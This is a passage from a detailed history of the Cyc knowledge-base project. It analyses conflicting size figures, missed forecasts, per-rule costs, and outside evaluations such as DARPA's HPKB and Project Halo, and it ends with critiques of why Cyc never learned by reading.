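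| 2004 | 2.2 million | 250,000 | | | | Cycorp researchers |
| 2010 | | | over 20,000 | | | descriptions of Cyc from that year |
| 2016 | 15 million rules | | | | | *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* |
| 2016 | 21.7 million | | | | | Sharma and colleagues |
| 2018 | 25 million rules | 1.5 million | | | $200 million | Computer History Museum |
| 2022–23 | 30 million | | 10,000 | 2,000 | $200 million | Lenat's 2022 history and other recent accounts; microtheories from Lenat and Marcus |

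### Why the counts disagree

Some of the rows can't all be true if they measure the same thing. Between 1989 and 1990 the knowledge base seems to grow tenfold, and between 2016 and 2018 it seems to gain 10 million rules. If 65 people had written those 10 million rules in two years and done no other work, each rule would have taken one person about a minute and a half.

The word "rule" causes some confusion. Strictly, it means only an if-then statement, but speakers have used it loosely, and Lenat put "rules" in quotation marks when giving the figure for 1989. The million assertions of 1990 probably included a great many simple facts that the 100,000 "rules" left out.

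The team also had to re-enter its existing knowledge when it moved to a more expressive language around 1990. The knowledge base held a million entries before the move and a million in 1995, so its size reflects almost none of the work done in those five years.

Better knowledge can even reduce the number of assertions. In 1995 Lenat called the exact number a red herring and gave the example of Cyc's thousand or so occupations. One assertion covers the general rule that, unless one occupation is a kind of another, having one tells you little about whether a person has the other. With that and about a thousand assertions such as "surgeons are doctors", Cyc doesn't need a million more such as "surgeons are rarely masons". If someone had entered the million first and then noticed the general pattern, the count would have fallen by about a million with no loss of knowledge.

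Concepts are just as hard to count. CycL has functions that build one term from another. For example, `LiquidForm` applied to nitrogen means liquid nitrogen. Liquid nitrogen therefore adds to the total number of concepts only if a builder creates a separate term for it.

Counts of Cyc's size also depend on which version was counted and whether stored conclusions were included. In 1995, Cyc had a million handwritten assertions and "millions more" that it had inferred and saved. OpenCyc, the free portion, had about 239,000 concepts and 2.1 million facts in its final release, from 2012. The drop from 20,000 microtheories in 2010 to 10,000 in 2023 may also reflect a difference in what was counted, since Cyc creates temporary microtheories for single tasks and the later figure covers only named contexts.

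### When Cyc would learn by reading

The plan depended on Cyc eventually taking over from the people who wrote its assertions, and its builders several times gave dates for when this would happen.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1990 | Cyc would start learning by reading in about 1995 | In 1995 Lenat described the project as moving toward that point |
| 1995 | Hopes for reading and machine learning within ten years were "very high" | In 2005 Cycorp had tools that helped people enter knowledge, and people still had to review it |
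| 2001 | 10 million assertions in 2002, 100 million by 2007, and everything humanity knows by 2011 | 2.2 million assertions in 2004 and 21.7 million in 2016 |
| 2018 | Cyc would cross the point in "less than five years" | In 2023 Lenat and Marcus wrote that a person checks each assertion before it goes in |

In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat cited "the doneness of Cyc" to explain why it was going commercial. He meant that most of the knowledge still to be added belonged to particular fields, such as finance or oncology. Cyc wasn't done by the standard of the original plan because it couldn't yet learn on its own, a limitation acknowledged in the 2018 forecast.

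The forecasts depended on a guess about how much knowledge Cyc would need. According to the transcript from the Computer History Museum, Lenat gathered a group at Stanford in 1983 to estimate the size of the task. Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, based his estimate on how fast people commit things to long-term memory and how much they could learn by the age of ten. Marvin Minsky, another founder, used the number of words in a dictionary, and the computer scientist Alan Kay used encyclopedia articles. All three arrived at about a million rules, and the group thought the work would take less than ten years. Lenat said in 2018 that they had all underestimated by a factor of ten, and that the team might not have started had it known.

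Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who had pioneered expert systems, described similar estimates in 1991, but there the million referred to concepts. That estimate was good, since Cyc had 1.5 million terms in 2018. But a program needs many assertions about a concept before it can do much with it, and in 2018 Cyc had about 17 per term.

These are estimates of how much a person knows. Nobody had a way to measure how much a program must contain before it can read, so the estimated threshold kept changing. A magazine report from 1991 put it at 10 million facts. Around 1990 the builders also estimated that their million assertions amounted to 0.1% of common sense and that Cyc would need 10% to 50%. Taken literally, that means 100 million to 500 million assertions, which they would have had to write in five years. By 2001 Lenat was aiming for 100 million.

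In 2018 Lenat said that most of Cycorp's staff had stopped writing new rules and were helping Cyc understand what it read on the Web. He said a large part of that task was working out the context in which a writer meant something. A program that reads "vampires fear garlic" has to decide whether the sentence belongs with zoology or with folklore. So the problem of choosing a microtheory, which had slowed the people who typed in assertions, also made it harder to replace them.

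### What one rule cost

In his 2022 history of the project, Lenat put the cost of one rule at about 80 minutes. This covers getting the knowledge out of whoever has it, as well as testing and debugging the result. The figure leads to an awkward sum:

1. A person who works 2,000 hours a year has 120,000 minutes.
2. At 80 minutes each, that person writes 1,500 rules a year.
3. In 2,000 person-years, the staff would write 3 million rules.

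Cyc has about 30 million assertions. Even if every employee had done nothing but write rules for 38 years, they would have written only about 3 million of them. Writing all 30 million in 2,000 person-years would allow eight minutes for each.

There is the same gap in money. Spending $200 million over 2,000 person-years comes to $100,000 per person-year, or $50 an hour, so a rule that took 80 minutes to write cost about $67. At that rate, 30 million rules would have cost $2 billion.

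Most of Cyc's assertions must therefore have been much cheaper than the rules Lenat had in mind. Many are simple facts of classification. "Surgeons are doctors" is one line of CycL, `(genls Surgeon Doctor)`, and someone working through a list of occupations can type dozens of such lines in an hour. OpenCyc consisted mostly of facts like this, at nearly nine per concept. If the full Cyc had the same proportion, its 1.5 million terms would account for about 13 million assertions. (This is only a rough guide, because Cycorp chose what to put in OpenCyc.)

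Another part came from outside sources. By 2002 Cycorp had mapped vocabularies and reference works into Cyc, including medical thesauri and the CIA's *World Factbook*. Once a person has worked out how a source's terms correspond to Cyc's, a program can convert the source in bulk. Saved conclusions may make up a further part.

Lenat's description doesn't fit the figure of 80 minutes per rule well. In the 2018 transcript he spoke of about 25 million "hand-entered" general rules. If people had typed them one at a time, they would have had less than ten minutes for each, with no time left for the inference engine or customers. "Hand-entered" may have included batches that somebody approved together, or the 80 minutes may apply only to harder rules. Cycorp hasn't published a breakdown that would show which.

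The average cost of an assertion fell from about $40 and 48 minutes of work up to 2002 to about $6 and seven minutes for each one added between then and 2018. A growing knowledge base may have made further entry easier, but staff could also have moved from difficult general rules to simple facts, or later totals could have counted more kinds of assertion. Commercial work could also have lowered the average, because banks and hospitals have usually written down their procedures already, unlike the unwritten rules for how people behave at a wedding. Even a sevenfold saving falls far short of the original goal, which was for the knowledge base to grow without people typing.

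The figures before 2002 are less reliable. Lenat's 1995 figure of 100 person-years would mean only 12 minutes per assertion, but the $40 million to $50 million spent at MCC would have paid for 400 to 500 person-years at the later rate. Perhaps Lenat counted only the people writing knowledge.

### What microtheories did to the cost

In 1998 Lenat concluded that dividing the knowledge base had made knowledge entry faster, but not fast enough.

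Dividing the knowledge base into microtheories saved time because it kept assertions short and because builders could often copy and edit a similar assertion from the same microtheory or a neighboring one. Someone adding a rule about funerals might start from a rule about weddings, which would already have the right relations in the right order and often the right microtheory.

The builder had to choose a microtheory for every new piece of knowledge or, worse, create one, which Lenat called "distracting and time-consuming". A quick guess only postponed the work, because somebody later had to trace a wrong answer to an assertion that was correct but in the wrong place. Builders who avoided the choice by filling a few enormous microtheories brought back the long rules and difficult debugging of the undivided knowledge base.

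Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, who studied ResearchCyc, the version for academic researchers, in 2010, wrote that choosing the right microtheory could easily take a trained ontologist several minutes, even one who knew Cyc well. The hierarchy was little help because every microtheory in ResearchCyc had a direct link to `BaseKB`, including those that already inherited from it through others. `ClothingGMt`, for example, inherited from `BaseKB` through a microtheory about artifacts and then one for the vocabulary of artifacts, but it also had its own direct link. Anyone who followed the direct links would have seen one flat list of thousands of names, while some of the indirect chains were 50 levels deep.

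Spending five minutes choosing a microtheory adds little to a rule that takes 80 minutes, but for "surgeons are doctors", the choice takes far longer than composing the assertion. Five minutes for each of 30 million assertions would come to 1,250 person-years, well over half the effort that went into the whole project. Builders can't have made the choice separately for most assertions, so they must have placed them in batches, copied the placement of a nearby assertion or left it to software.

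In the Computer History Museum's transcript of the 2018 meeting, Lenat recalled a worry from the early 1980s that adding a rule to an expert system would take longer and longer as the number of rules grew. Microtheories removed one cause of that increase, since a new assertion no longer had to agree with everything else in Cyc. But as microtheories multiplied, there were more of them to choose from. Lenat proposed his twelve dimensions as a remedy.

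### Attempts to make entry cheaper

One approach was to let people write in English, and by 2001 Cycorp's staff had begun to teach Cyc partly this way. The software translated as much of a sentence into CycL as it could, and a person resolved the rest. Each addition was supposed to help with the next sentence, because a program that has facts about pens and boxes is better at telling a writing pen from a playpen. Lenat expected the public to join in over the Internet and bring Cyc to 10 million assertions within a year, but three years later it had 2.2 million.

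Cycorp built tools for people without training in logic. In 2005 its researchers described several that were meant for thousands of volunteers, but at the time a fairly small number of volunteers were using just one of them. A game called FACTory, from the same year, showed players a statement and asked whether it was true, false or nonsense, or whether they didn't know. Players earned points for agreeing with the majority. They only had to judge assertions, which is quicker than writing them. Lenat said that some people played for 50 hours a month, but Cycorp doesn't seem to have published how many assertions the game produced.

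Between 2008 and 2011, a Twitter account posted statements that Cyc had supposedly just learned and asked readers whether they were true. Even if readers had confirmed all 15,764 posts, they would have supplied less than 0.1% of the assertions Cyc had in 2016.

Cycorp's researchers also tried to extract facts from the Web. In a system they described in 2005, Cyc started from a question it couldn't answer, such as who founded a certain organization. It turned the question into English phrases with a gap at the end ("the organization was founded by …"), sent them to Google, and translated whatever filled the gap into CycL. It discarded candidate facts that contradicted the knowledge base and searched again to see whether the completed sentence appeared elsewhere. A person reviewed the rest. The researchers called their results preliminary.

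This method suits facts with a name or date in them, because people publish those. It is much less suited to the knowledge Lenat's team originally set out to collect. Few web pages mention that you have to be awake to eat, for the same reason that encyclopedias don't. Such a system could therefore add assertions quickly and still leave the expensive part to be written by hand.

Two years later, Cycorp's researchers tried to automate the choice of microtheory. They trained three standard machine-learning methods on assertions that people had already placed, then tested whether the methods could place others. They reported that all three succeeded. Such a program could save the few minutes an ontologist spends on each choice, and it would be essential for adding thousands of facts from the Web. But because it learns from existing placements, it would also reproduce the builders' mistakes, including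 the habit of putting too much into a few enormous microtheories.

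## What Cyc could do: tests and uses

Outsiders rarely got to test Cyc. Its builders published many demonstrations, but the best-documented tests by other people took place in the decade from 1994, and each covered only a small part of what Cyc was meant to do.

### A visitor with a list of questions

In 1994, near the end of Cyc's time at MCC, the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited the project with a prepared list of questions, but hardly got to them. According to *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a mailing-list message that summarizes Pratt's report, Cyc seemed to cover less than a third of what Lenat's optimistic accounts had led Pratt to expect. *CYC: Building HAL* reports that Pratt found Cyc impressive as an experiment, but somewhat unstable and not ready for use outside a narrow range of tasks.

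Shortly before Pratt's visit, the team had cut Cyc's knowledge base to a quarter of its size by removing redundant assertions. By the time of the message, Cyc had 1.4 million assertions, about three times as many as Pratt had seen, but the message's writer doubted that the extra ones would have changed Pratt's impression.

The visit was one person's look at a demonstration and produced no scores. Most of the list went unused, so nobody can tell how many of the questions Cyc would have answered. People sometimes assume that Cyc was asked the questions. In *AI humor of the day*, a forum thread about ChatGPT's later answers to Pratt's list, one participant stated that somebody had asked Cyc the same questions in 1994.

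### Questions about a crisis in the Persian Gulf

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a far more systematic trial. Its High Performance Knowledge Bases program had a budget of $34 million over three years, ending in 1999. The aim was to find out whether developers could build very large knowledge bases quickly by reusing existing ones.

One of the program's test problems was about a fictional crisis in which fighting between Saudi Arabia and Iran closes the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. The systems had to answer an intelligence analyst's questions, such as what risks Iran would face if it closed the strait. The organizers generated the questions from templates with slots for countries, actions and dates. The templates allowed billions of questions, so a team couldn't store an answer to each one. But the teams had the templates and about a hundred sample questions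 months in advance.

Two teams competed. The company Teknowledge worked with Cycorp and used the whole of Cyc. The contractor SAIC combined several smaller knowledge bases with general theorem provers, and took from Cyc only some of its most general concepts. The test in June 1998 went as follows:

1. Each system answered a batch of about 110 new questions.
2. The teams had four days to improve their systems, which then answered the same questions again.
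3. The systems answered a new batch of similar questions, to show whether the improvements were general.
4. The organizers changed the scenario and repeated the cycle.

Experts gave each answer four marks from 0 to 3, for its correctness, its explanation, its sources and the way the system had represented the question. In the first rounds, both systems got full marks for correctness on 60% to 70% of the questions they answered. After the change of scenario, Teknowledge's system was about ten percentage points ahead. It also answered more questions throughout. Both systems improved between test and retest, and they kept most of the improvement on the new questions. Both did much worse when judged only by the lowest of each answer's four marks, as a demanding user might judge them, but Teknowledge's system still got a good lowest mark about twice as often as SAIC's.

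This is Cyc's best result in an outside test, but it's hard to say how much of it came from common sense. For the first year's questions, the Teknowledge team added about 8,000 concepts and 80,000 assertions to a knowledge base of just under a million. There were about 550 different questions, counting the samples, so the team added roughly 145 assertions per question. Nobody ran the system without the new assertions, or with them and only a little of the old Cyc. The rival system also had different software and staff, so the gap between the two scores doesn't isolate Cyc's contribution.

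### Getting past a bombed bridge

Another problem in the same program was to predict how an enemy would repair or get around a damaged bridge or tunnel, and how long that would take. Planners need this to decide whether the target is worth bombing. Kingston (2001), in *High Performance Knowledge Bases*, compared the four systems that attempted it. Two of them ran on Cyc, one from Teknowledge and one from the University of Edinburgh.

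Cyc had never served as a planner before. Teknowledge's system worked backward from a goal, such as getting a convoy across the river, through actions that could achieve it. To explore a possible action, such as bulldozing a riverbank, it created a hypothetical microtheory, added assertions to it and asked Cyc what followed.

General knowledge saved work here. The team wrote one rule saying that you must have control of a device to use it. Cyc already classed clearing rubble, clearing mines and cutting into a riverbank as kinds of one general event, so the rule covered all of them, and the team didn't need separate rules for recovery vehicles, mine plows and bulldozers.

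The Cyc-based systems did not win the contest. The University of Southern California's system was the only one to attempt all 55 test items. George Mason University's attempted fewer and got more of them right. Neither ran on Cyc, and the evaluators judged that both performed at the level of an expert. Edinburgh's Cyc-based planner was accurate on the few problems it tried, while Teknowledge's tried more but was less reliable.

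### How much of the old knowledge was useful

The program also tried to measure reuse. Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues (1999), in *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?*, studied the program's first year and found that some kinds of existing knowledge helped more than others. They defined the reuse rate as *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of terms a task needs and *k* is the number of those already in an existing knowledge base. The same fraction can be calculated for assertions.

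Researchers at SRI International, a research institute on SAIC's team, applied this to their own work on the Gulf crisis. They started from an ontology of about 3,000 general terms, drawn mainly from Cyc, and ended with about 30,000 axioms. *Ontology Construction Tool Kit* (Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues, 2000) reported that about 15% of what they needed came from the Cyc-derived ontology and about 80% from the knowledge base they had built themselves by the time the tests began.

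The rate varied with the subject. Cyc already had everything the team needed to represent time and paths such as pipelines. For space, it had a relation for bordering on something, but the team had to define "eastern" and "western". For the test question "Has post-Shah Iran launched ballistic missiles in wartime?", the team reused Cyc's terms for weapons, for who performs an action, for the device used and for one time being later than another. It had to add the concept of a ballistic missile, which it placed under weapons.

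The 15% doesn't measure the value of Cyc's common sense, because the shared ontology had no if-then rules. SRI's team borrowed a vocabulary and a classification, and wrote its own rules. The percentage also depends on the size of the new knowledge base. If SRI had written twice as many axioms about terrorism, the share from Cyc would have fallen, although the borrowed terms would have saved just as much work. The 80% is flattering because, as *Using Prior Knowledge* (Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues, 2000) points out, many of the second year's questions repeated the first year's.

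The people who reused the ontology had to spend time understanding it, and they didn't want all of it. SRI's team first took only 446 of its 16,434 axioms and wrote a program to find which other axioms its chosen terms depended on. Aitken, at Edinburgh, argued in *Extending the HPKB-Upper-Level Ontology* (1998) that the ontology needed reorganizing and that its builders should document the reasons for their design. Chaudhri and colleagues added that knowledge engineers' preference for their own representations was also an obstacle to reuse.

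Doug Foxvog, the former Cycorp ontologist, had a better experience. In *The Best Reuse comes from Use* (DeBellis, 2023), an online discussion, Foxvog described reusing Cyc in later jobs for medical records, materials science, recipes and food allergies, and drug interactions. Cyc's general concepts greatly reduced what each project had to add. This may have been because Foxvog knew Cyc so thoroughly after seven years at Cycorp, as Foxvog acknowledged. Michael DeBellis, who started the discussion, argued that you need to understand most of an ontology before you can really reuse it, whereas a programmer can use a software library without looking inside. If so, Cyc's size helped its own staff but made it harder for others to reuse.

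### Project Halo: a chemistry exam

The questions in the DARPA trials came from people inside the program, but Project Halo used a kind of exam that already existed. Vulcan Inc., Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company, wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions about much of science, and began with a six-month pilot. It hired teams from Cycorp, SRI International and the German company Ontoprise, and gave each four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. The exam followed the format of the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, through which American high-school students can earn university credit.

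The exam had 100 new questions: 50 multiple-choice, 25 that mostly asked for calculations or short answers, and 25 "free-form" ones that tested understanding and went a little beyond the syllabus. The programs didn't have to read English. Each team had two weeks to translate the questions into its formal language, and a committee checked that the translations didn't hint at the answers. Vulcan's staff then ran the programs on machines the teams couldn't access. Three chemistry professors gave every answer separate marks for correctness and explanation.

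| | SRI | Ontoprise | Cycorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge at the start | A library of general concepts | None | About 14,000 concepts from Cyc |
| Correct on multiple choice | About 70% | About 70% | Just over 50% |
| Running time in the exam | 5 hours | 2 hours | Over 12 hours |
| Running time after later improvements | 30 minutes | 9 minutes | 27 hours |

All three systems did better than Vulcan had expected. Most of the professors gave each one over 40% for correctness, roughly a 3 out of 5 on the real exam, where the average student got 2.82. SRI came first overall and Cycorp last, though the differences were small. Cycorp did slightly better than the others on calculations and short answers.

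Cycorp's multiple-choice score was low partly for reasons that had little to do with chemistry. Its program first tried to prove one of the five options correct. If it couldn't, it tried to prove options wrong. Sometimes several remained, and it returned them all, which earned no marks. The other teams had decided for each question which approach their program should take.

Cyc's explanations lost marks for being long. SRI and Ontoprise wrote English templates for the steps they considered important, whereas Cyc can put any step of a proof into English automatically. It reported every step, including the arithmetic, and some explanations ran to more than 16 pages. The professors rarely found mistakes in them. One comment was "calculations are correct but once again buried".

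The free-form questions were the fairest test of whether Cyc's general knowledge helped, since some needed a little common sense. SRI's system did markedly better on them. Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of either rival's, but its team couldn't show any measurable benefit from the extra knowledge. The size partly explains why the program was slow. After improvements, Ontoprise's program was 180 times as fast as Cycorp's.

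Halo didn't test common sense, however. Vulcan chose this part of chemistry because it was self-contained, and 70 pages of a textbook cover most of what a student needs. Broad knowledge should matter most when a question goes beyond the subject, as when a patient lies to a doctor. Halo did show that general knowledge brought no visible advantage in a well-defined technical field, where paying customers often need help.

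Each team's work cost about $10,000 per page. At the $50 an hour that Cyc's overall figures imply, that is 200 hours per page. Lenat's original plan allowed a day per paragraph. Cycorp had not yet shown that it could merge the new chemistry back into the main knowledge base. Vulcan concluded that experts in each subject should enter the knowledge themselves. *Project Halo Update* describes the resulting system, AURA, which specialists in physics, chemistry and biology could use to write a knowledge base.

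### What customers used it for

The best-known product of Cycorp's government contracts was a Terrorism Knowledge Base, meant to hold everything relevant about terrorist groups, including their members, leaders, finances, tactics and past attacks. Cyc could then combine facts from separate reports. If one report placed a group's bomb-maker in a city and another recorded a theft of explosives there, an analyst could ask which groups had both the skill and the opportunity. Cyc's general knowledge of time, place and membership made such inferences possible, but most of the content was specifically about terrorism. Cycorp is the main source for what the system could do, since the agencies that might have confirmed its usefulness seldom discuss their tools in public.

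The drug company Glaxo reportedly used Cyc for over a decade to merge several large dictionaries of pharmaceutical terms. Different companies and countries use different names for the same thing, and Cyc helped staff match them. This work relied more on Cyc's concepts and its ability to spot conflicts between classifications than on everyday knowledge about people.

The Cleveland Clinic project has the fullest public record. Ogbuji, Blackstone and Pierce (2007), all on the Clinic's staff, described the problem it was meant to solve. Each medical discipline kept its own special-purpose databases, often with ambiguous terms, so researchers could not easily answer questions that spanned several of them. *Harnessing Cyc to Answer Clinical Researchers' Ad Hoc Queries* (Lenat, Witbrock et al., 2010) describes the system that Cycorp and the Clinic built. Eugene Blackstone of the Clinic also co-wrote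 this paper, so the customer shared responsibility for its claims.

Suppose a researcher types "patients over 60 who had an infection after a valve replacement". The system works roughly like this:

1. It translates the phrases it recognizes into fragments of CycL: a patient, an age over 60, an infection, a valve replacement, one event after another.
2. It looks for ways of joining the fragments, and rejects those that conflict with grammar, medical knowledge or common sense. It is the patient who is over 60, not the valve, and the infection belongs to the person who had the operation.
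3. If only one sensible combination remains, that is the query. The paper reports that this happens surprisingly often.
4. The system sends a series of requests to the databases and combines the results.

The Clinic also ran a stored set of 275 queries every quarter to produce the figures on its heart operations that it had to report to an outside body. This regular, practical use is stronger evidence than a demonstration.

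Cyc's common sense could have helped in step 2. According to the paper's abstract, the team extended Cyc by only about 2%, but that is still a lot of knowledge. Two percent of the 2.2 million assertions that Cyc had in 2004 would be 44,000, and Cyc had grown since then. The percentage also doesn't show how much of the existing knowledge the system used, so it is only weak evidence that this knowledge contributed most. Foxvog noted that most of Cyc's general concepts were irrelevant to any particular project, although different projects needed different ones. To measure what the general knowledge contributed, the team could have hidden it and counted how many queries the system still understood.

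By 2016 a new company, Lucid, was selling Cyc to businesses. MIT Technology Review reported that Lucid was working with the Cleveland Clinic to find suitable patients for clinical studies, and that it planned a personal assistant that would make fewer foolish mistakes than Apple's Siri. Lucid's chief executive was the source for these plans. Lenat was also looking for customers in the oil industry, and in February 2018 he gave a web seminar to petroleum engineers, *Why "AI" is Only Half the Answer*. There is even less evidence of Cyc's use in finance. Lenat named it as a field where Cyc still needed specialist knowledge, which suggests that general knowledge alone wasn't enough for banks. Foxvog remarked that Cycorp hadn't publicized many of its projects for paying customers.

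The claims that Cyc was useful commercially come mostly from Cycorp and its partners. Customers kept paying, some of them for years, so they presumably got something useful. But they bought Cyc together with the work of Cycorp's staff, who wrote new assertions and, according to the former employee catpolice, a good deal of special-purpose code. Their satisfaction is therefore evidence only that the combination worked.

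### OpenCyc and ResearchCyc

For a long time, outsiders who wanted to judge Cyc could hardly get hold of it. Phil Goetz, who wanted to use it for interactive fiction, complained on the discussion network Usenet in 1994 that MCC had promised to send the forms but never did. He added that Cyc was free, but only to people who signed a nondisclosure agreement and had good enough computer security. The programmer David Whitten supplied some of the missing information in *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0* (Whitten, 1996).

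Cycorp opened Cyc to outside users in stages. In 2002 it released OpenCyc, which anybody could download and use. The first version had only 6,000 concepts and 60,000 facts, but later ones were much larger. Cycorp also provided an inference engine, but without its source code. ResearchCyc followed in the mid-2000s, free for noncommercial research. It contained many more facts and rules than OpenCyc, along with a large dictionary and tools for translating between English and CycL.

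OpenCyc, the public version of Cyc, mainly classified things. It had concepts for people, night, sleep and waking up, but lacked the rules that connect them: people normally sleep at night, lie down to do it, and don't like being woken. Those rules are the common sense that Lenat's team had set out to collect, so testing OpenCyc would have revealed little about Cyc.

ResearchCyc had such rules, but people found it hard to use. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran reported on their attempts in *Experiences Using the ResearchCyc Upper Level Ontology* (2007) and returned to the problem in *Usability of upper level ontologies* (2010). One obstacle they found was the difficulty of choosing a microtheory, which slowed even trained ontologists.

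About 600 research groups had ResearchCyc licenses by 2017, the year Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc. The company said OpenCyc was meant to show researchers what was missing from ordinary ontologies, and that this didn't require new releases. By the end of 2019 Cycorp no longer supported ResearchCyc either. Copies of OpenCyc survive, but researchers can no longer get a current version of Cyc to experiment with.

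### Why there are no benchmark scores

AI researchers now usually compare systems on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and several of these are supposed to test common sense. The Winograd Schema Challenge, proposed in the early 2010s, consists of sentences like Lenat's example about the police and the demonstrators, where telling who "they" are requires knowledge of the world. CommonsenseQA, from 2019, has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Cycorp has published no scores for Cyc on tests like these, although everyday knowledge was the point of the project.

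One obstacle is that the questions are in English and Cyc reasons in CycL. In Project Halo, each team took up to two weeks to translate 100 questions. At that rate, CommonsenseQA would take a team nearly five years. Translating by hand would also spoil some of the tests. Anyone who writes "the police feared violence" in CycL has already answered the question of who "they" are. A translator could avoid this by writing out both readings and asking Cyc which has the better arguments, but then somebody would have to check that the two versions were equally fair, as Halo's committee did. If Cyc did its own translating, a wrong answer might come from a misread sentence rather than a gap in its knowledge.

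These difficulties make a test expensive but not impossible. Cycorp could have translated a random sample of 200 questions and published the results, but it had little commercial reason to. Its customers were paying for answers about their own data, and a low score would have been bad publicity. Outsiders would have had a reason to run a test, but they had no copy of the full system, and most of the well-known benchmarks appeared as Cycorp was withdrawing the versions outsiders could use.

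Cycorp's researchers did publish experiments, and the company's list of publications for 2006 and 2007 includes papers on distinguishing the senses of a word, placing new knowledge in the ontology and guiding inference. These papers concern particular components and don't measure how much common sense Cyc has. The closest thing to a general score comes from the 2016 study by Sharma and colleagues, but Cycorp's staff wrote the questions and were likely to ask about things they knew Cyc covered.

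Because these scores are missing, nobody outside Cycorp can say what fraction of ordinary common-sense questions Cyc could answer, or whether that fraction rose as the knowledge base grew from one million assertions to 30 million, so outsiders can't calculate how much an extra million assertions helped. The missing scores don't show that Cyc would have done badly.

### Cycorp after Lenat

Lenat died in August 2023, shortly after finishing the paper with Marcus. Cycorp continued to offer Cyc as a commercial product. On its undated *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the company invites prospective clients to request a demonstration. It says Cyc has "some 25 million assertions", the same number Lenat gave in 2018, and claims that the inference engine can turn these into trillions of usable pieces of knowledge.

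Such a page shows what the company sells, but not how well it is doing. As a private company, Cycorp doesn't have to publish its accounts, so its revenue and number of customers in 2025 and 2026 aren't public. The page also doesn't show whether the staff still add general common sense or only what clients need. Cyc in 2026 is a proprietary system that you can see by asking Cycorp for a demonstration, much as Pratt did in 1994.

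## Competing explanations of the outcome, and the comparison with language models

Cyc never reached the point of learning by reading, and Cycorp published no tests of how much common sense it had. With so little evidence, people have explained the outcome in very different ways. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". In a tribute published after Lenat's death in 2023, Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who co-wrote Lenat's last paper, described it as a pioneering experiment that "never fully gelled", neither a success nor a failure.

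### Logic as the wrong medium

In the 1997 case study, Copeland argued that Cyc's builders had formalized ideas as basic as substance and cause too hastily.

Cyc treated a substance as the set of all its instances, so gold was the set of all gold nuggets, rings, teeth and so on. But a set is defined by its members, so adding one makes a different set, while gold would still be the same substance if the world contained one more gold ring. Copeland also pointed out that "gold is valuable" implies that your brass buckle would have been valuable if it had been gold. This doesn't follow from "every member of the set is valuable", because the buckle isn't a member.

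Cyc's builders represented causation by writing "if X then Y" and labeling it "causal". In classical logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever Y is true, whatever X is. Suppose Freddie squashes a french fry with a fork. Then "if Dan steps on the fry, it gets squashed" is true, and stepping on a fry is the kind of event that can squash it. Cyc's definition would let a builder label this sentence causal, and Cyc could then reason backward from the squashed fry to Dan having stepped on it.

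Copeland also uses a standard puzzle about change, in which an assassin loads a gun, waits two minutes and shoots Freda. By default, loaded guns stay loaded and living people stay alive, but these defaults can't both hold here. Either the gun stayed loaded and Freda died, or Freda survived and the gun had somehow become unloaded. Guha's solution was to prefer the story whose changes Cyc's rules can explain. Cyc has a rule that shooting people causes death, but nothing to explain how the gun became unloaded. Copeland replied that once Cyc also has a rule that taking out the bullets unloads a gun, its rules can explain both changes, which leaves no reason to prefer either story.

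Copeland quoted the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who remarked in 1991 that Lenat's team proposed to do in a fairly short time what other people spend their lives on. Lenat answered that Cyc didn't need the one correct theory. In 1995 he wrote that the team had built sets of microtheories covering the common cases of time, causality and substance, without looking for a general solution to any of them. Cyc had several models of time, for example, each in its own microtheory.

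Copeland predicted that the simplifications would do little harm at first and more as the knowledge base grew. The contradictions that Schulz and colleagues found in OpenCyc give this some support, since one of them came from confusing geographical regions with things that exist in time. But a better theory of substance wouldn't have helped with the best-documented failures. These were questions in the 2016 study by Sharma and colleagues that timed out, often because the engine had tried irrelevant rules.

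Copeland also worried about contradictions. Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum had compared the knowledge base to a set of separately supported buttes, so that a tremor under one needn't bring down the others. Copeland thought this "looks like quicksand", because conclusions drawn in one butte would be available in all the others, and a contradiction could spread until Cyc answered yes to any question. Microtheories, which Copeland didn't discuss, partly solve this problem because a contradiction in one reaches only those that inherit from it.

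Some former staff developed similar doubts from experience. A programmer who spent two summers at Cycorp as a teenager recalled that one slightly wrong fact could break a whole chain of reasoning, whereas people's performance declines gradually when their information is a little off. Cyc collected and compared several arguments to address this, but that helps only when there is more than one. Another programmer, who wrote much of Cyc's early code, left in 1989 dissatisfied with how arbitrary some of the knowledge was, but later came to value the project again.

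Copeland did not think that Cyc's failure, if it came, would settle whether logic can represent common sense, since the project might fail simply because the task was too difficult.

### Whether people could ever write enough

Another explanation is that Cyc would never have learned by itself, however much knowledge people entered by hand. Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) excerpts an essay by Yuxi Liu, who concluded that the project had failed. According to Liu, Lenat expected Cyc to start learning from texts and its own experiments once people had primed the "knowledge pump", but the breakthrough "never came".

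Hiring more people wouldn't have solved the problem. Lenat and Marcus reported that when Cycorp tried larger teams, their total output generally fell, because the work became less coherent and the chains of reporting grew longer. The former summer programmer believed that Cyc's performance, plotted against the money spent, would level off well below human ability. Cycorp has published no such plot, so this is only an impression.

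The missed forecasts don't show whether the threshold lay further off than Lenat thought or didn't exist. Lenat's own diagnosis in 2023 was that Cyc's understanding of English still wasn't good enough, and he hoped that language models could help. Liu found a difficulty in this:

1. Translating English into the right CycL takes common sense. The translator has to decide, for example, which kind of "pen" a sentence means.
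2. Translating CycL into English takes very little, because the CycL terms are already unambiguous. Cyc did it with templates.
3. So a program that translates English into CycL well must already have the common sense.
4. Lenat had long held that a program can't get common sense by training on text from scratch.
5. Yet language models, which train on text from scratch, were now supposed to do the translating.

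Lenat and Marcus could reply that they asked the model only for a rough draft of the translation, which Cyc would repair using its own knowledge. The objection then depends on how much repair the drafts need. If they need a lot, the result depends mainly on Cyc's knowledge, but if they are nearly right, the model has acquired most of the common sense that Lenat thought people had to type in.

### Secrecy and missing tests

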